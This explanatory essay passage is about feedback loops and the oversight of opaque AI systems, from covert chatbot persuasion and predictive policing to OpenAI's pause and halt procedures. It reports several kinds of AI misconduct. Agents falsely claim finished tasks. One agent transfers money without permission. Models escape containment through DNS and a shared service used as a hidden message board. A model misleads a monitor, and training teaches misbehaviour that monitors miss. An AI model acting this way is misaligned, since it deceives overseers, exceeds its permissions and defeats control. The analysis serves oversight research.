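A persuasive system may still have few chances to persuade anyone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for ordinary tasks over eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

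| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a specific payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect on support for basic income was too small to distinguish from zero, partly because the topic rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the topic.

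Lack of exposure can't explain the whole difference. If the covert persuasion affected only the 60 percent who saw a mention, its average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject. Timing also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

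These results suggest that a chatbot has limited power to change users' political views in secret. They are less reassuring about an adviser that people consult on a particular decision. A director who asks whether to approve a merger has already raised the topic, so the adviser doesn't have to wait for it to come up. Persuasion fades over several months, but that doesn't help if the director signs the contract that afternoon. The experiments tested effects on policy opinions and small donations, so the effect on a business decision could be quite different in size.

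Operators can limit this kind of reach without understanding the model. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about the same length and at the same speed as the debaters, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching but was still as persuasive as they were. The limit seems to have worked mainly by cutting factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, so it would also make an honest adviser less informative.

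An agent can also extend its reach through persuasion if a person has to approve its commands and relies on the agent's explanation of why they are safe. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation made this mistake, though it was an AI model rather than a person. A reviewer who sees the proposed command and independently checks its likely effects is harder to mislead.

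## Feedback to operators and back into the system

How much damage an agent does depends on what it can reach and how soon someone finds out that it has gone wrong. People use "feedback" for information about a system's effects, whether it goes to operators or back into the system. Operators get feedback when, for example, a customer tells a company that its agent has deleted the wrong account. This limits the harm an opaque system can do, because people can correct a fault once they know about it. Feedback can also return to the system as input or training data, as when a chatbot reads its own earlier posts before writing the next one. This can turn a small fault into a large one without anybody changing the code.

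### What makes a report of an error useful

Feedback to operators works best when it is fast, accurate and independent. It is fast if someone who can correct an error hears about it soon after it happens. It is accurate if it matches what happened, with few missed errors and few false alarms. It is independent if it doesn't rely on the system's own account or on people with a reason to hide the error.

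Fast feedback can be inaccurate. When twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with language-model agents, several agents immediately reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. An operator who trusted these reports would not have learned of the failure. Checking the files directly would have been almost as quick and would have relied much less on the agent's own account.

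Hurricane forecasters find out within days how far a predicted track was from the real one, but a bank may never find out about some of its lending errors. Suppose a credit model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them repay. The bank can see that 95 percent of its loans were good, but it can't see how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. Its records would look the same whether that number was 40 or 300, and waiting longer wouldn't reveal it.

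The bank could learn more by lending to 20 of the rejected applicants, chosen at random. If 15 of them repaid, it could be fairly confident that the model was turning away more good borrowers than bad ones. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, but it could run the test without anyone understanding the model.

Independence also depends on who holds the records. After an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI did not give lawmakers the logs, according to The Next Web (2026), and Representative Greg Casar called the refusal deeply concerning. However, outsiders did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account, because two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

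Feedback from use can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model the company had trained for long tasks and released to a limited number of its own staff. The staff saw kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

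### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a bookshop forecasts how many copies of a novel it will sell each week, and gives the book more shelf space when the forecast is high. Ten people a week would buy it anyway. The extra space adds one sale for every two copies in the forecast, so on average

sales = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

Every week, the shop retrains its forecast by setting it to the previous week's sales. It sells 10 copies before it has a forecast, so the first forecast is 10. Sales then rise to 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, so the next forecast is 15. The one after that is 17.5, and the forecasts keep rising towards 20. At 20, the forecast matches sales, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. But the forecast has doubled sales, since the shop would sell only 10 copies without it.

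In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it helped to produce would give the same model again, as happens in the bookshop at 20. Their main results are conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model. In the bookshop, whether it does depends on the factor that multiplies the forecast.

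| Factor | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | Approaches 100 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Rises by 10 every time |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Rises by more every time |

If the factor *k* is between −1 and 1, the forecast approaches 10 ÷ (1 − *k*). If *k* is above 1, it grows without limit. A real shop would eventually run out of customers, but the formula can't predict when.

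If the factor is negative, retraining can make forecasts alternate between too high and too low. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a road, drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, and the actual delay in minutes is 50 − 1.5 × forecast. A forecast of 20 would be exactly right. But if the app starts at 22 and retrains on each result, its forecasts run 22, 17, 24.5 and 13.25, with a larger error each time. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 synthesis of this research, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps. If the app moved only halfway towards each new result, its forecasts would run 22, 19.5, 20.1 and 19.97. With the same change, the forecasts of a bookshop with a factor of 1.2 would still grow without limit, but more slowly.

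A stable model isn't always the most accurate one. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes it from a performatively optimal model, which has the smallest error on the outcomes that follow from its own use. Suppose the standard deviation of the bookshop's sales is a tenth of the forecast, so sales become more erratic as the forecast rises. At a forecast of 20, the average squared error is 4. A forecast of 19.2 would be slightly too low on average, but it would reduce the error to about 3.85 by making sales steadier. A model could therefore become more accurate by making people more predictable, whether or not that was good for them.

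### Why accuracy cannot reveal the loop

A cookbook that sells 20 copies a week wherever the shop puts it has the same figures as the novel, with a forecast of 20, sales of 20 and an error of zero. The accuracy figures don't show that the shop is creating half the demand for the novel and none of the demand for the cookbook.

To tell them apart, the shop has to change how it plans. If it plans as though the forecast for each book were 16, the novel will sell 18 copies and the cookbook will still sell 20. The novel's sales fall by 2 when its forecast falls by 4, which gives the factor of 0.5. A real shop would need many weeks or many branches to separate this effect from chance.

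While the forecasts are still rising, the errors are visible but easy to misinterpret. The shop predicted 10 sales and made 15, which looks like growing demand. Perdomo and colleagues point out that when people ignore performativity, it appears as an unwanted shift in the data, and they routinely respond by retraining. Retraining the bookshop's model removes the error but leaves the feedback loop in place.

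Reading the model wouldn't reveal the loop either. The shop's rule, "predict last week's sales", is transparent, but it doesn't mention shelves. To find the loop, someone has to know what the shop's staff do with the forecast. Opacity still makes the problem worse. A manager who can read the rule can see that the forecast depends on past sales and ask what affects those. A large network may use thousands of inputs in ways nobody can trace, so it is much harder to know which of them its own outputs have altered.

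### Predictive policing

In policing, a forecast can also change which events enter the record. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second because they had patrolled the first more. If they now divide 100 patrols in proportion to those records, and each patrol records one incident, the new records will again be 60 and 40. The first district will keep its 60 percent share indefinitely, and as the data accumulate, the police will probably become more confident in the wrong ratio.

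If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, that district's share of recorded crime rises to 80 percent after one round and 87 percent after two. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur, with police returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the patrols are, so they weaken the loop, but they don't remove it.

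Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy that treats the prediction system as a black box and changes only its inputs so that it learns the true crime rate. In the example, dividing incidents by patrols gives one incident per patrol in both districts, so the apparent difference disappears. The police can make this correction without knowing how the model works, as long as they know where they sent their patrols.

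Researchers have found similar effects with real crime data. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on PredPol, a popular commercial system that identified predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. Arrests there became training data for later predictions. The chapter describes the same kind of loop in hiring, where a tool that learns from past employees favours similar applicants, who then become the next examples of good employees.

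*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems in Baltimore. With all three, bias grew over time in most scenarios, unless a change in the data moved the focus of policing to different neighbourhoods. In every scenario where equality improved, policing was shifting away from the racial group that had received more of it at the start. The improvement might therefore have been temporary, with policing on its way to a bias against another group. The researchers did not run the simulation longer, because changes in the underlying pattern of crime would have made the cause hard to identify.

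In such a case, an audit on a single day could easily have produced a favorable result. The systems also responded differently to the feedback, so a result for one may not hold for another. Simulations rely on an assumption about how closely officers follow the forecasts, which is probably a large source of error when anyone applies the results to a real city.

### Language models that read their own output

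A language model can enter a feedback loop without retraining, because its earlier outputs can become part of its input. Alexander Pan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one example, an agent tasked with increasing Twitter engagement read its earlier posts and made the next ones more controversial. Engagement and toxicity both rose. In another, an agent that had to pay a bill got an insufficient-funds error and moved money from another account without permission.

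The models in those experiments are now several generations old, but the warning about testing still applies. A test that gives a model one prompt and grades one answer would miss both problems, because the first post may be harmless and the transfer happens only after the error. Several agents can also form a loop. In the two-week exercise with twenty researchers, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

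Slower feedback happens through training data. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase one and a half times as often as the texts it learned from, and developers train the next model on a mixture of human writing and the old model's output. Each round of training then multiplies any change in the phrase's frequency by 1.5 times the generated share of the data. If that share is below two thirds, the multiplier is less than one and the frequency settles at a stable level. Above two thirds, the phrase becomes more common with every generation until nearly every text contains it. This example simplifies a result in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), which reports a proof that such retraining converges if the generated share is small enough. Uncommon kinds of text may also disappear from the output, a problem researchers call model collapse.

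### When reports of errors become training data

Developers often use reports of misbehaviour to train the next version of a model, so feedback to operators also goes back into the system. This usually makes the model better, but it can also make the reports less accurate.

Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times, 90 times openly and 10 times in a way that is hard to see. A monitor catches 90 percent of the open cases and 10 percent of the hidden ones, and training removes exactly the behaviour the monitor catches.

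| | Open cases | Hidden cases | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82 | 82% |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 18% |

Misbehaviour falls by 91 percent, but alerts fall by 98 percent, so an operator who counted alerts would think the model much safer than it was. Real training could do better by teaching the model a general lesson about misbehaviour, or worse by teaching it to hide more. One precaution is to keep a second monitor whose alerts never influence training and compare its results with the first monitor's.

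### Perrow's account of accidents

Operators may receive accurate reports and still be too slow to use them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will inevitably have serious accidents. Their parts interact in complex ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't immediately understand. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure in one part quickly affects others, with little slack in which to intervene.

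Perrow's conclusion depends on a system being both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to correct a mistake in one department. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures can combine in a way that confuses the operators, who have only minutes to work out what is happening. Extra safety devices don't always help, because each one adds more interactions.

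Complex interaction resembles computational opacity, but it concerns a whole installation and the people who run it. Tight coupling leaves less time to understand the system, and opacity depends partly on how much time there is.

The main objection is that many complex, tightly coupled systems run safely for years. Researchers at Berkeley studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power operations, and called them high reliability organisations. Their record is good evidence that organisation and training can greatly reduce accidents, but weaker evidence against Perrow's claim that accidents will happen eventually, because he didn't say how often they would happen. A thousand days without an accident are statistically compatible with a rate of about one a year.

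It is also unclear how much of this success would carry over to AI. Air traffic controllers handle similar flights every day and quickly learn about their mistakes. AI developers frequently replace their models with more capable ones, so they have less time to gain experience with each one.

### OpenAI's pause and halt procedure

OpenAI had two incidents in 2026 that fit Perrow's description fairly well. In July, a research model got around the controls meant to keep it offline during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model also wrote files to an internal service for storing software components. Agents that should have been isolated from one another used the service as a message board, and it gave them a route to the internet. One agent's output could therefore become another's input through a channel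 that OpenAI hadn't intended. On 4 July the service became unstable and stopped, and the security response began the next day.

In the second incident, on 20 September, a model training on a research question found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept running for about two and a half hours, roughly nine tenths of the incident's length, until someone ended the job by hand.

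OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a stricter rule in August. After a highest-priority alert, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied and worked in September, the run would have ended within about 45 minutes. The rule suits opaque systems because people need to understand what a model is doing only if they want to let it continue.

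The monitoring relies partly on reading the model's activations. Small classifiers examine them at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). During the pause, engineers added ways to block internet access at two independent layers. Like a second reviewer, a second layer adds most when its failures are unrelated to those of the first. Perrow's theory gives reason to doubt that the failures are always unrelated, because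 a shared service or a single mistaken assumption can defeat both layers.

In Perrow's terms, a pause loosens the coupling by giving people time to investigate before the next failure. OpenAI has also made individual jobs easier to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every job in which a research model produces output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 日本時事新聞, the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop mechanism. The delay comes from cached permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

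The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job or an automatic rule triggers the stop. If the alert takes 15 minutes and people use the full 30 minutes to decide, the halt takes just over 1 percent of the total time. Better interpretability tools could shorten the decision by helping responders find out sooner what the model was trying to do. An automatic stop could remove the decision, but with more false alarms. OpenAI now stops jobs automatically when its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

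OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem. If each issued one command a second, they would issue 350,000 commands in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect. A halt can't undo what the agents have already done, so OpenAI still needs to limit what they can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, therefore combines monitoring with sandboxes, blocking safeguards and training meant to make the models behave as intended.

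Control Room also adds a shared component that every research job depends on, which is the kind of added complexity Perrow warned about. OpenAI has reduced this danger by making model output stop if Control Room fails. This is sensible for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and money. The choice would be harder for an agent managing a hospital's equipment or halfway through moving a company's database, because stopping suddenly could also do harm.
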